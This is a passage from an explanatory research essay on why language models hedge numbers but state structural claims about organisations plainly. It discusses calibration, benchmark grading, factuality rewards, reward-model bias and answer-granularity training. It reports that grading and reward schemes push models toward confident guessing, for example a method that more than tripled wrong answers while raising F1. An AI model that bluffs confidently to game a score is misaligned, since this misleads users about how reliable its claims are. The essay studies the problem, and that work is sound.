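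Mühlenbernd then had GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the same speakers. All three reproduced the direction of every effect that was significant in people, though Gemini often more than doubled the influence of the situation. These models have therefore learned that "about" can make a speaker seem less competent, and that this depends on the setting. The study tested only their ratings, so it doesn't show whether the association affects their own writing. It also didn't test shields such as "I think it has four divisions", so it remains a hypothesis that shields hurt a writer's image more than approximators do.

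### How the guesses spread

The other explanation starts from how a model would answer the same question many times. Suppose the Velmark Water Authority has 2,900 employees and five divisions, and a model that knows little about it is asked 20 times how many employees it has and 20 times how many divisions. The figures are invented.

| Question | Answers in 20 runs | Share of the most common answer |
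|---|---|---|
| How many employees? | 3,000 (5 runs); 2,800, 2,900 and 3,100 (3 each); 2,700, 3,200 and 3,500 (2 each) | 25% |
| How many divisions? | Four (12 runs); three and five (4 each) | 60% |

The headcounts vary, but 18 of the 20 are within 10% of 3,000, so "roughly 3,000" summarizes them fairly. It is also true. The answers about divisions vary far less, so the model is more confident about them by the usual measure of sampling agreement. But the most common answer is wrong, and "roughly four" would be an odd way to correct it.

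The headcounts vary because many nearby numbers are also plausible. Sources may also give different figures because they count contractors or part-time staff differently, and the number changes over time. The answers about divisions vary less because the model can guess from what such agencies are usually like. The errors in the FirmCORe benchmark, where models favoured the most common direction of a relation between companies, are consistent with this kind of guessing. A model might write "roughly" because its guesses vary, but this is less certain, and nobody seems to have tested it separately for numbers and structure.

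Changes in values over time explain fewer numerical errors than one might expect. *norregel* (Nicolaysen, 2026) tested models on amounts, percentages, age limits and similar values in Norwegian law. Each of the 880 questions in the main analysis asks for the value in force on a given date, and the benchmark includes a dated history of each rule, so it can distinguish outdated answers from those that were never right.

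| Model | Correct | Outdated | Otherwise wrong | No readable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.7% | 6.5% | 46.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.2% | 6.5% | 40.9% | 12.4% |

Opus 5.5 gave 57 outdated values and 408 other wrong ones. Of the 408, 49 were values that took effect later, and 359 appeared nowhere in the rule's recorded history. Confusion about dates therefore accounts for less than a quarter of its wrong numbers. The true share is probably a bit higher, because some of the 359 may predate the records, and because in about a quarter of the questions the right value had also applied earlier, so an outdated answer would look correct. Still, most of the wrong values look invented rather than outdated.

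Nicolaysen also tested whether models give outdated answers more often about rules that changed after their training data ends. In a second set of models, the share of outdated answers was 17.8 percentage points higher for those rules. But recently changed rules tend to have more past values, so a random guess is more likely to match one of them. When only the most recent different value counted as outdated, the difference fell to 3.9 points, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to 12.7. Nicolaysen reasonably concludes that the effect is not robust.

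The type of number made a larger difference. Opus 5.5 was right on 70.8% of percentages but 32.9% of amounts in kroner. This may be because a percentage, like a number of divisions, has fewer plausible values and is therefore easier to guess.

Some models seemed less likely to give recent values. Claude Opus 4.5 gave no readable answer to 30 of 36 questions about rules that changed after its training data ends, compared with 39 of 531 about earlier ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 1 of 36 and 3 of 531. This is only suggestive, because an unreadable answer could be a refusal or a formatting failure. The required answer format, a bare value on the last line, also discouraged hedging words such as "about", and none of the questions concerned structure.

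### Facts that appear once

A mathematical result about rare facts helps to explain which claims a model is likely to get wrong. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) distinguish between systematic and arbitrary facts. Systematic facts follow from rules, as 17 < 252,395 does, so a model can get them right without having seen them. No rule determines an arbitrary fact, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. Birthdays are also arbitrary, which may be part of why a model gave three wrong dates for Kalai's.

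Their argument concerns a model that writes statements without a prompt, and it has three steps.

1. Count the facts that appear exactly once in the training text, and divide by the number of documents. By a classical result in statistics, the Good–Turing estimate, this share is close to the probability that the next document will contain a fact the model has not seen. If 20% of documents contain a once-seen fact, about 20% of new documents will contain an unseen one.
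2. A model that imitates the training text well should therefore produce unseen statements about 20% of the time.
3. The model cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and there are vastly more false ones. Nearly all of that 20% will be false.

With a probability of at least 99%, and under the assumptions below, this gives:

> Hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

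Here n is the number of training documents. If the once-seen share is 20%, n is one million, miscalibration is 5% and the ratio of facts to falsehoods is negligible, the model must hallucinate at least 20 − 5 − 0.7 = 14.3% of the time. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that Kalai and Vempala also prove a matching upper bound, so this lower bound can't be much higher for a well-calibrated model.

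Here, a model is calibrated if it produces statements as often as they occur in the source of its training text. This differs from the usual sense, in which 80% of the claims made with 80% confidence are true. Kalai and Vempala expect pretraining to encourage this kind of calibration, and later tuning to reduce hallucinations partly because the model loses it. The bound therefore applies most directly to a model before it is tuned into a chatbot.

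Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often facts were repeated. They trained very simple language models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. They then trained four small transformer models on invented biographies and again found fewer hallucinations when fewer facts appeared only once. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by about 40% in one of these models, because the model became more likely to produce facts it had learned well. The biographies combine dates with job titles and employers, and the researchers leave open whether the results extend to other types of fact.

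More training text won't necessarily remove the problem. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that under similar assumptions the problem depends on how often a model produces statements that were not in its training data, which they call innovation. In this framework, a model that only repeated its training text would avoid hallucinating, but it could not describe anything new. A model innovates in this sense when it fills in an unfamiliar authority's structure from typical cases.

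Kalai and Vempala extend their bound to several types of fact, with a separate once-seen share for each. This could be very useful for the hypothesis because it ties the expected errors to something researchers can count in training text. No one appears to have counted these shares for the types of claim in the Velmark answer. The expectations in the table are plausible but untested.

| Claim | How often text is likely to repeat it | Can a model guess it? | Expected errors |
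|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Often, since many mentions include it | Often, from the name | Few |
| Founding year | Fairly often, in profiles and histories | Only roughly | More for obscure organisations |
| Headcount in a given year | Rarely, since each year has its own figure | Only roughly | Many, but often close |
| Reporting line | Rarely, outside the organisation's own documents | Sometimes, from typical structure | Mostly in unusual organisations |

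The simplest version of the theory's bound assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, which is doubtful for structural claims. The assumption is roughly right for lunches, but an unfamiliar agency is much more likely to have four divisions than forty. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge a similar exception for "predictable eaters", people whose lunches follow a pattern. A model could learn the pattern and hallucinate less.

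Structural claims therefore fall somewhere between arbitrary and systematic. Learning typical structures should help a model make fewer errors on average, so the theory gives no reason to expect more errors about structure than about numbers. It does suggest that the remaining errors will look plausible, because they will describe an unusual structure as if it were typical.

### When agreement should match accuracy

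A model that guesses from typical structure is overconfident if its answers agree with each other more often than they are right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) investigated when this agreement matches accuracy. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, its most common answer is right for 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

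Pretraining doesn't target calibration directly, but the researchers explain why it could arise anyway. Suppose that for each question in some set, a model's most common answer makes up 70% of its responses, but that answer is right for only 60% of the questions. The model could then predict its training text better by making its most common answer less likely whenever that share is 70%. Pretraining should find such an easy improvement, as long as the model can predict at the start of a response how its answers would be distributed. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvements of this kind remain, but the claim that pretraining finds them is partly conjecture.

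They tested it in more than 650 experiments with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Many of the tuned models were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the original and one tuned on example answers were better calibrated than one that had also been through preference training.

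Step-by-step reasoning disrupted calibration in a different way, by making pretrained models underconfident on mathematics. Their most common answer to the school-level problems was almost always right, but many samples gave a different answer. The proposed mechanism no longer applies because a model can't easily predict its final answer before it has worked through the problem.

A pretrained model could plausibly be semantically calibrated on structural claims, because a question such as "How many divisions does it have?" has a short answer and the model could probably predict how its answers would be distributed. Suppose it has no specific information about 100 agencies, 60 of which have four divisions. If it answers "four" in 60% of runs for each agency, its most common answer is right for 60 of the 100. Repeated answers may therefore agree on the wrong number for one agency even when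 the model is perfectly calibrated across all of them.

That average can hide miscalibration in a smaller group. Suppose 20 of the agencies came from mergers, and only six of those 20 have four divisions. The model's 60% confidence is then 30 points too high for the merged agencies and 7.5 points too low for the other 80, of which 54 have four. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that calibration holds on each set of test questions, which they consider plausible if such questions make up a reasonable share of the pretraining text. Questions about the divisions of merged water regulators surely don't, so pretraining would have done little to correct the error, especially if the model couldn't tell which agencies had merged.

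Tuning could also make a well-calibrated guess overconfident. Suppose, for example, that it squares the probability of each answer and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. In the example of the 20 runs, the share for "four divisions" would rise from 60% to 82%, and the share for "3,000 employees" from 25% to 39%. If both were calibrated before tuning, the model would be overconfident by 22 points about divisions and 14 points about the exact headcount. "Roughly 3,000" would still describe its guesses well. Real tuning is more complicated, and the effect could be quite different in size, but this example shows how the same training could do more harm to structural claims.

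None of these experiments separates structural claims from other facts, so the account remains a hypothesis for structural claims. A test could distinguish it from imitation by comparing numbers and structural claims on which the model's sampled answers agree equally often, first in a pretrained model that continues a document and then in its tuned version. If the pretrained model still hedges the numbers more, imitation is the better explanation. If the difference disappears, the spread of the guesses is probably enough to explain it.

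## How grading and preference training treat a hedged answer

After pretraining, developers tune a model by rewarding some answers over others, and they choose between versions partly by benchmark scores. Either step could discourage hedging. The effect could also differ between types of claim, if "about 3,000 employees" earns a different grade or reward from "I think it has four divisions".

### Why guessing pays

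*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al.) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Under this grading, guessing scores better on average than leaving a blank whenever the guess has any chance of being right. For example, if a model assigns a 20% probability to an agency dating from 1974, answering "1974" earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

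The researchers imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The guesser scores higher on a right-or-wrong test even though it tells users more falsehoods, so a developer who selects models by such scores will tend to select guessers. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better whenever the search fails to produce a clear answer.

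They also examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the researchers conclude from its rubric that an answer admitting ignorance may score lower than a passable one with invented facts. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a version of the paper published in *Nature*, makes the same case against tests that measure only accuracy.

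Tests graded only as right or wrong favour precise answers as well as confident ones. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives "September 30" as a typical bluff where "Sometime in autumn" would be more honest. A grader looking for a date gives the vaguer answer no credit.

The remedy they propose is to charge for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs p points and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with confidence c in its best guess can then expect:

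> Expected score of a guess = c − (1 − c) × p

A guess has an expected score above zero only if the model's confidence, c, is greater than p/(1 + p), where p is the penalty for a wrong answer. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for 3 points and 90% for 9 points. The researchers want benchmark questions to include the threshold, so that the required confidence is explicit. They also want this change made to the main benchmarks, because developers can easily ignore a separate hallucination test if admitting doubt lowers their models' scores everywhere else.

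The argument identifies an incentive but doesn't measure how strongly it affects any model. Developers clearly don't all follow that incentive. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 faced the same public benchmarks, but in SimpleQA Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to commit to an answer about two-thirds of the time, while GPT-4.1 almost always committed to one. OpenAI also stresses in its summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

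A penalty for wrong answers could produce the pattern in the Velmark answer without any bias about structure. In the earlier example of 20 runs, the model's most common headcount came up 25% of the time and its most common number of divisions 60% of the time. If those shares match the chances of being right, a model facing a 1-point penalty should state "four divisions" but not commit to exactly 3,000 employees. With no penalty it should state both, and with a 9-point penalty neither. The result also depends on the grader's tolerance. In that example 90% of the headcounts were within 10% of 3,000, so if the grader allowed that margin, the headcount would be a safer claim than the number of divisions.

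The proposal, though, sorts answers only into right, wrong and "I don't know", so it has no category for "roughly 3,000". The researchers acknowledge that the categories are incomplete and that people also signal doubt by hedging, leaving out details or asking questions. They don't address the choice of wording, so a grader has to decide separately how much credit to give a hedge.

### What "around" does to a score

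Haas and colleagues published the full grading instructions for SimpleQA Verified, which show how one grader makes that decision. The grader is a language model that marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The table lists some of the examples in its instructions, slightly shortened. For the first four, the right answer is 120k citations, and the grader accepts anything from 118k to 122k. For the others, the right answer is Barack Obama's children, Malia and Sasha.

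| Answer | Grade |
|---|---|
| "119k" | Correct |
| "100k" | Incorrect |
| "around 100k" | Not attempted |
| "more than 50k" | Not attempted |
| Malia and Sasha, "but I'm not sure" | Correct |
| Possibly a child named James | Incorrect |
| Malia, and unsure about the other | Not attempted |
| Two children, with no names | Not attempted |

Adding a shield such as "I'm not sure" doesn't change the grade. The model still gets the point for a right name and an error for a wrong one. But an approximator such as "around" turns a wrong number into a non-attempt, because under the grading instructions "around 100k" neither confirms nor contradicts the right answer.

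None of the examples puts "around" before a number within the accepted range, as in "around 120k". If the grader marks such an answer as correct, adding "around" can only help the model's score, because the model still gets the point when its number is close and avoids an error when it isn't. If the grader marks it as not attempted, the model loses a point it would have earned without the hedge.

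Avoiding an error is worth something only if the final score counts errors. Plain accuracy doesn't, so "around 100k" and "100k" both earn nothing. The benchmark's headline score, F1, does count them to some extent. It is the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly and the share of its attempts that are correct. This simplifies to:

> F1 = 2 × correct answers / (all questions + attempted questions)

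Each extra attempt adds one to the denominator of F1, so it raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 55.6%, so its threshold is about 28%, equivalent to a penalty of about 0.4 points per error. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had an F1 of 11.1%, so its threshold is below 6% and all but its least likely guesses raise its expected score.

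Under these rules, a coarse answer about a person avoids the penalty just as a coarse number does. The answer with no names in the table is an example. But the model has to give up more information to make an answer about a person coarse. "Around 100k" adds one word and still tells the reader the model's best guess, whereas an answer about a person avoids the penalty only if the model leaves out the name or refuses to settle on one. In the Velmark case, "roughly 3,000 employees" would avoid the penalty, but "I think the laboratories report to the inspections division" would not. "The laboratories report to one of the technical divisions" probably would, but it leaves out most of what the reader wanted to know.

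Margins complicate the comparison. The original SimpleQA rules required numbers to be correct to the last significant figure, so the grader marked 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle as wrong because the true figure was 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues allow a margin of about 5% for that question, which has much the same effect as adding "about" to every answer, so a model has less need to write the word itself. Of the 201 numerical answers they sorted by margin, 89, mostly small counts, required an exact match. "Four divisions" would also require one, so it would be graded as strictly as a name.

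Where these rules penalize errors, they therefore make it easier for a model to avoid the penalty by hedging a doubtful number than by hedging a doubtful reporting line. The rules are for comparing finished models, and no developer is known to use them as a training reward.

### Rewards that researchers have published

Some academic researchers do publish the rewards their methods use. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five methods that train models to be more accurate and tested them all on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta.

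One of the five, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. A guess with confidence c earns 2c − (1 − c) points on average, which is more than the 1 point for declining only if c is above two-thirds. Kalai and co-authors recommend this kind of incentive, but its effect was sensitive to the training setup. When the researchers used the published learning rate, or skipped a preliminary stage of training on examples, the model refused to answer. In the version they trained for the comparison, the refusal rate barely changed.

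*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes another method, FactGRPO. It rewards a model for writing long answers with many claims that a web search supports, and gives no credit for declining to answer. The trained model became much more willing to answer short questions from SimpleQA.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% | 5.7% |
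| After FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% | 6.6% |

The F1 score improved even though wrong answers more than tripled and right ones rose by less than two percentage points. When F1 is 5.7%, even a 3% chance of being right is enough for an extra answer to raise the expected score, and about 4.5% of the additional answers were right. If each error had subtracted 1 point, the result would have fallen from −12 to −48 points per 100 questions.

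The evidence doesn't establish that the reward causes the guessing, because each method trains the model on example answers before applying its reward. Amatya and colleagues found that the reward step changed accuracy on short questions by no more than 0.7 percentage points, and they think the examples had already fixed the format and length of the answers. They also gave FactGRPO only a tenth of the training steps used in the original work. A third method, FAITH, has a reward that favours appropriate refusals, but its example answers are the short correct answers from quiz datasets. The model learned to reply in a word or so and never declined a SimpleQA question. A reward for caution may therefore have little effect if every example answer is an unqualified statement.

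### Which claims an automatic checker covers

A reward for long answers needs a way to check dozens of claims at once. Song, Kim and Iyyer (*VERISCORE*, 2024) built a widely used checker, VeriScore, to compare finished models. Researchers have since turned it into a training reward, which *Only Say What You Know* (2026) includes as one of two representative methods for comparison.

VeriScore uses a language model to go through an answer sentence by sentence and list the verifiable claims. It then searches Google for each claim, and another model uses up to ten results to judge whether the claim is supported.

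The instructions for the first step are to "focus on the named entities and numbers in the sentence". A checker that followed this literally would pick out "3,000", "1974" and "the Coastal Board" from the Velmark answer but might miss "is a regulatory agency". If the checker overlooked claims about category and structure, training a model on its verdicts would do little to make the model more careful about such claims, which could explain the pattern.

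The worked examples in the same instructions suggest the opposite. The model is supposed to extract two claims from a sentence about sweet potatoes, that the roots are starchy and that people use them as a root vegetable, and neither involves a number. It is also supposed to extract an existence claim from a description of a NASA programme, that NASA has a programme of that name. Examples in a prompt usually influence a language model as much as the instructions do, so VeriScore probably extracts many category and existence claims. Most claims about reporting lines also name a division, which should help the extractor pick them out.

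Finding evidence is probably the harder part. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with the search results for each. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. VeriScore labels the last two groups "unsupported", so a true claim that the search can't confirm counts the same as a false one.

Claims that connect two things are especially hard to confirm from search results. In one case, the results never mentioned that Google maintains Angular, a software framework, so annotators could not confirm a claim about "Google Angular" until someone read to the end of a web page. An agency's internal reporting line is much more obscure than Google's connection to Angular. Amatya and colleagues later had two people check 300 of VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims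 it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

The main part of FactGRPO's reward is the number of claims the checker supports divided by one more than the total number of claims. Adding a claim raises this figure on average only if the chance that the checker supports it is higher than the figure already is. Before training, the model's biographies averaged 27.6 claims with 12.0 supported, which gives 12.0/28.6, or about 42%. Suppose a reporting line is 70% likely to be true, but the search finds evidence for only half of the true ones. The checker would support it 35% of the time, which is below 42%, so the model could learn to leave it out. A category claim that is 90% likely to be true and nearly always documented would be worth including.

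On this account, the checker would penalize structural claims too heavily, and the model would learn to omit them. If the extractor misses these claims instead, the reward has no effect on them. Neither Song and colleagues nor Amatya and colleagues break down their results by type of claim, so it is unclear which happens more often. The idea that structural claims receive less correction is therefore a reasonable guess without direct support. Running the extractor on a few hundred labelled sentences would show what share of each type of claim it picks up, and running the checker on true claims of each type would show how many it wrongly rejects.

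The treatment of hedges is just as uncertain. The extractor's instructions exclude opinions and hypotheticals but have no rule for "I think" or "roughly". If the extractor drops "I think it has four divisions" as an opinion, the hedge protects the model from a penalty. If it extracts "The authority has four divisions", the hedge has no effect. Small differences in wording can affect the human verdicts too. One annotator refused to accept that parents "can" choose a child's eye colour because the search results used only "could".

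### Hedges in tuning data

Models also learn when to hedge from the example answers in instruction tuning. Ulmer and colleagues counted expressions of certainty and doubt in 10,000 items from each of four public tuning datasets: Aya, Tülu 3, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat. They sorted the expressions into strengtheners, which make a statement sound more certain; weakeners, such as "might"; and ambiguous cases. Strengtheners outnumbered weakeners in every dataset except Tülu 3. However, in every dataset except Aya, most expressions were ambiguous, so the imbalance could be smaller or larger than it looks.

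The count is consistent with the general lack of hedging in models' answers, but it can't explain why models would hedge some types of claim more than others. The listed expressions describe how sure the writer is, so they are mostly shields and their opposites. The researchers did not count approximators or record what each expression referred to, so a dataset could be full of phrases like "about 3,000" and still appear to have few weakeners.

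The researchers also found that the expressions most common in samples of books, news and other text tended to be the most common in answers from six commercial models, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53. Imitation would produce this pattern, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the models were trained on those particular texts.

Some of the hedging that models imitate has little to do with doubt. Ulmer and colleagues put 250 trivia questions to six models in different roles. In a neutral setting, most of the models expressed their confidence in either words or figures, or not at all. When a model played a citizen answering a monarch, it almost always expressed uncertainty about the same questions, often in both words and figures. People hedge more with those who have power over them, and the models had apparently learned to do the same. Hedges added out of politeness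 won't necessarily fall on the claims most likely to be wrong.

### How reward models score a hedge

In preference training, a reward model usually scores the chatbot's answers in place of human judges. Developers train the reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, so if people prefer confident answers, it will score those answers higher and the chatbot will learn to favor them.

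Ulmer and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave reward models the same kind of statement in different wordings. Plain wording, which the hypothesis predicts for structural claims, scored highest. Statements with strengtheners scored lower, and those with weakeners received negative scores.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether the preference persists in five newer reward models, most of them close to the best available. They took right and wrong answers to questions in mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, and wrote each in two ways: "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". A sensible reward model should rank them in this order:

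1. the right answer, stated plainly
2. the right answer with the hedge
3. the wrong answer with the hedge
4. the wrong answer, stated plainly

All five models reversed the end of the list, scoring a plain wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%. Training on such scores can therefore reward a chatbot more for a confident wrong answer than for a hedged right one.

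The researchers then removed from each reward model the part of its internal activity that distinguished hedged from plain answers. Afterwards, the models scored plain wording higher on questions they could judge correctly and hedged wording higher on those they got wrong. The reward models evidently had some information about which answers were doubtful, but their bias against hedging had outweighed it.

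A reward model can also learn to score hedged answers higher. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained one on pairs in which the preferred answer tended to have more hedge words. The correlation between its preferences on other questions and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The preferred answers were also longer and more likely to contain exclamation marks, so the effect isn't purely about hedging. Even so, the result suggests that how a reward model scores hedges depends on the data its developers choose.

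The evidence about human raters is less direct, because researchers mostly infer their preferences from the reward models. Ulmer and colleagues cite psychological studies in which confident speakers were more persuasive at first but lost credibility once they proved wrong, while hedged statements earned more lasting trust. Someone who rates an answer once, without checking it, would be swayed by the confidence but wouldn't discover the error.

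Raters who do check may not check everything. The 12 readers in the study by Mei and colleagues mostly looked up precise details such as dates and numbers. If raters do the same, they will catch more wrong headcounts than wrong reporting lines, and preference training will put more pressure on the model to be careful with numbers. This is speculative, because those readers were not rating answers to train a model.

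The kind of hedge could matter as much as the kind of claim. Fein and colleagues tested a shield, and Ulmer and colleagues describe the other experiments in terms of expressions of certainty and doubt. If reward models penalize "I think" but not "about", preference training would remove hedges from structural claims, which are mostly hedged with shields like "I think", and leave them on numbers. This would produce the pattern in the Velmark answer even if the type of claim made no difference to raters or reward models.

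This explanation has the most evidence of any in this section, but half of it remains untested. "About" might carry a penalty too. In Mühlenbernd's study, both people and language models rated speakers who gave approximate numbers as less competent than those who gave exact ones. A small experiment could measure whether "about" or "I think" carries the larger penalty. Researchers could use several reward models to score "It has 3,000 employees", "It has about 3,000 employees" and "I think it has 3,000 employees", then do the same for "It has four divisions" and "I think it has four divisions". They would need true and false versions of each sentence, because the scores may partly reflect whether a statement is true as well as how it is worded.

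### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI (2025) tells its assistant to answer without "excessive qualifications" where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. The rule appears in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave, with examples such as whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. It is aimed at false balance, so it gives a model no reason to drop "I think" from a doubtful claim about an organisation. However, a rater or reward model that applied the rule loosely could still discourage such hedges.

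Some of the sample answers in the document resemble the pattern. One gives the average distance from the Earth to the Sun as "about 150 million kilometers". Another says without hedging that a jirga is "a traditional council of elders" that resolves disputes. Both are good answers, since the distance is rounded and the definition is well established. A third, written after a web search, gives average exam scores to the exact point and includes a citation. Three samples are too few to establish a house style, but they show that hedging a number and stating a category plainly is often competent writing.

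OpenAI has since revised the rules. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an update on August 18, 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another update on October 29, which covered subjects such as human intent, oversight and memory. Of these changes, the guidance on premises comes closest to a rule for one type of claim, because false claims that something exists often enter an answer as premises. The guidance should help when a user asks for the names of four divisions and the authority has only three, but it may help less when the model introduces the false premise itself, as it did with the merger with the Coastal Board.

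## Making wording match confidence for every type of claim

A model that is unsure of a claim can add a shield, such as "probably", or make the claim coarser. If someone asks when Albert Einstein was born, it could answer "probably March 10, 1879" or just "1879". The full date is wrong, since Einstein was born on March 14, and "probably" doesn't show whether the day, month or year is in doubt. "1879" is correct and shows which part of the date the model can supply. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, use this example to argue that models should adjust an answer's granularity, or how specific it is.

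Coarsening also has a drawback, because the reader never sees the model's best guess at the day. It is easier for dates and places than for structural claims, most of which have no obvious coarser version. Researchers have mainly worked on dates and places.

### Finding what several answers share

*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduces GRANOLA (from "granularity of labels"), a test that gives coarse answers some credit by listing several right answers to each question, from fine to coarse. It has 12,452 questions, averaging 2.9 answers each. For a question about the label behind a piece of music, for example, "Rock Records" and "a Taiwanese record label" are both correct. An answer counts as accurate if it matches anything on the list. A separate score for informativeness gives full credit for the finest answer and progressively less for coarser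 ones.

The same researchers devised DRAG (decoding with response aggregation), a method for producing coarser answers. The model answers a question several times, and a language model then states what the answers have in common, or "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for the birth date of Mark Bils, a professor, its answers included three wrong dates in the right year: March 22, May 19 and August 15, 1958.

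On GRANOLA, Google's PaLM 2-M, now an old model, got 50% of the questions wrong with ordinary decoding. When allowed to say "I don't know", it got a little over a third wrong but declined to answer about 20%. DRAG reduced errors by about as much while declining only 7%, because 20% of its answers were coarse but correct, up from 5%. Some of those may have been guesses, since a model could infer "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name, as Yona and colleagues point out.

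GRANOLA also shows that coarse answers about organisations are hard to rank. In a manual check, about 9% of the examples had answers in the wrong order. For the owner of a stadium, "a public university" came before the more specific "a public university in Utah". Another 6% had a coarse answer that anyone could infer from the question, such as "a music label".

### Training a model to stop at the right level

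DRAG needs several answers every time someone asks a question. Ellinger and Groh used a similar idea to train models that need only one.

1. They asked each model for the birth and death dates and places of 1,640 prominent people, and drew 20 answers to each question.
2. They found the finest value that at least 16 of the 20 answers supported. If the answers gave different days in April 1991, for example, that value was "April 1991".
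3. They rewrote the model's own answers to state only this value. If no value reached 16, the training answer was "I don't know".
4. They fine-tuned the model on the results, along with a few examples from GRANOLA.

The training answers therefore depended on each model's knowledge. For LFM2.5, a model with 1.2 billion parameters, 89 answers were full dates and 728 were centuries. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, 1,318 were full dates and 53 were centuries.

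To score the trained models, the researchers had to decide how much a year is worth compared with a day. They measured how far an answer narrows down a span of 1,000 years:

> Value of a correct answer = log(1,000 / years left open) / log(1,000 / (1/365))

A day leaves 1/365 of a year open and is worth 1. A month is worth 0.73, a year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. A wrong answer scores −1 at any level, and "I don't know" scores 0. The expected score is then:

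> Expected score = confidence × value − (1 − confidence)

If a model is 95% sure of the year, giving the year has an expected score of 0.95 × 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.46. Giving the day has an expected score of 2c − 1, where c is the model's confidence in the day, so it beats giving the year only if c is above 73%. If the model is only 60% sure of the day, it should give the year, because the day's expected score is just 0.20.

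A coarse answer is also worth giving only if it is fairly likely to be right. Naming a day needs more than 50% confidence to beat "I don't know", naming a year more than 65%, and naming a century more than 85%. The cut-off of 16 answers in 20, or 80%, is a compromise, and it produced the best average score of the four cut-offs the researchers compared. With this cut-off, a model still learns to name a century at 80% agreement, which has an expected score of −0.06 if agreement matches accuracy.

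The table shows scores, multiplied by 100, for people the researchers kept out of training. The last column shows what the original model would have scored on dates if it had cut every answer to the one level of precision that worked best for it, which was the century for LFM2.5 and the year for the others.

| Model | Accuracy on dates | Score on dates | Score on places | Dates cut to one level |
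|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 13.8% → 56.0% | −73.5 → 3.5 | −34.1 → 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38.4% → 69.5% | −23.8 → 29.6 | −12.0 → 4.8 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.0% → 70.1% | 20.0 → 37.5 | −19.3 → 12.5 | 29.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0% → 62.6% | −2.6 → 15.5 | 19.2 → 16.5 | 29.9 |

Training improved the score on dates for all four models and the score on places for three. For Gemma, though, always giving only the year would have worked much better than training. The gains also depend on the penalty for errors. With no penalty, training would have lowered every model's score on places.

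Samples can all agree on a wrong answer. All 20 of Gemma's answers gave 1898 as the chemist Harold Urey's birth year, and so did the trained model, but he was born in 1893.

Every model became more accurate on four kinds of relation left out of training: who owns something, who wrote a work, whom someone married, and which label represents a musician. Qwen's accuracy rose from 20.3% to 52.8%. When asked who wrote *Henriade*, LFM2.5's answer was Jean Racine before training and a French author afterwards. The second answer is correct, since Voltaire wrote it.

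Coarse answers also showed a weakness on these relations. The researchers compared pairs of answers, ranking a correct answer above "I don't know" and "I don't know" above a wrong answer. Under this ranking, an empty reply such as "an author" won more often than it lost against every model, trained or not. Gemma's original answers also beat its trained ones, mostly because the trained model gave wrong answers where the original had declined to answer. Anyone who rewards coarse structural claims will need to avoid rewarding empty ones.

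### Adjusting each claim in a long answer

The Velmark answer has several claims that need different levels of detail. Some methods edit such answers one claim at a time.

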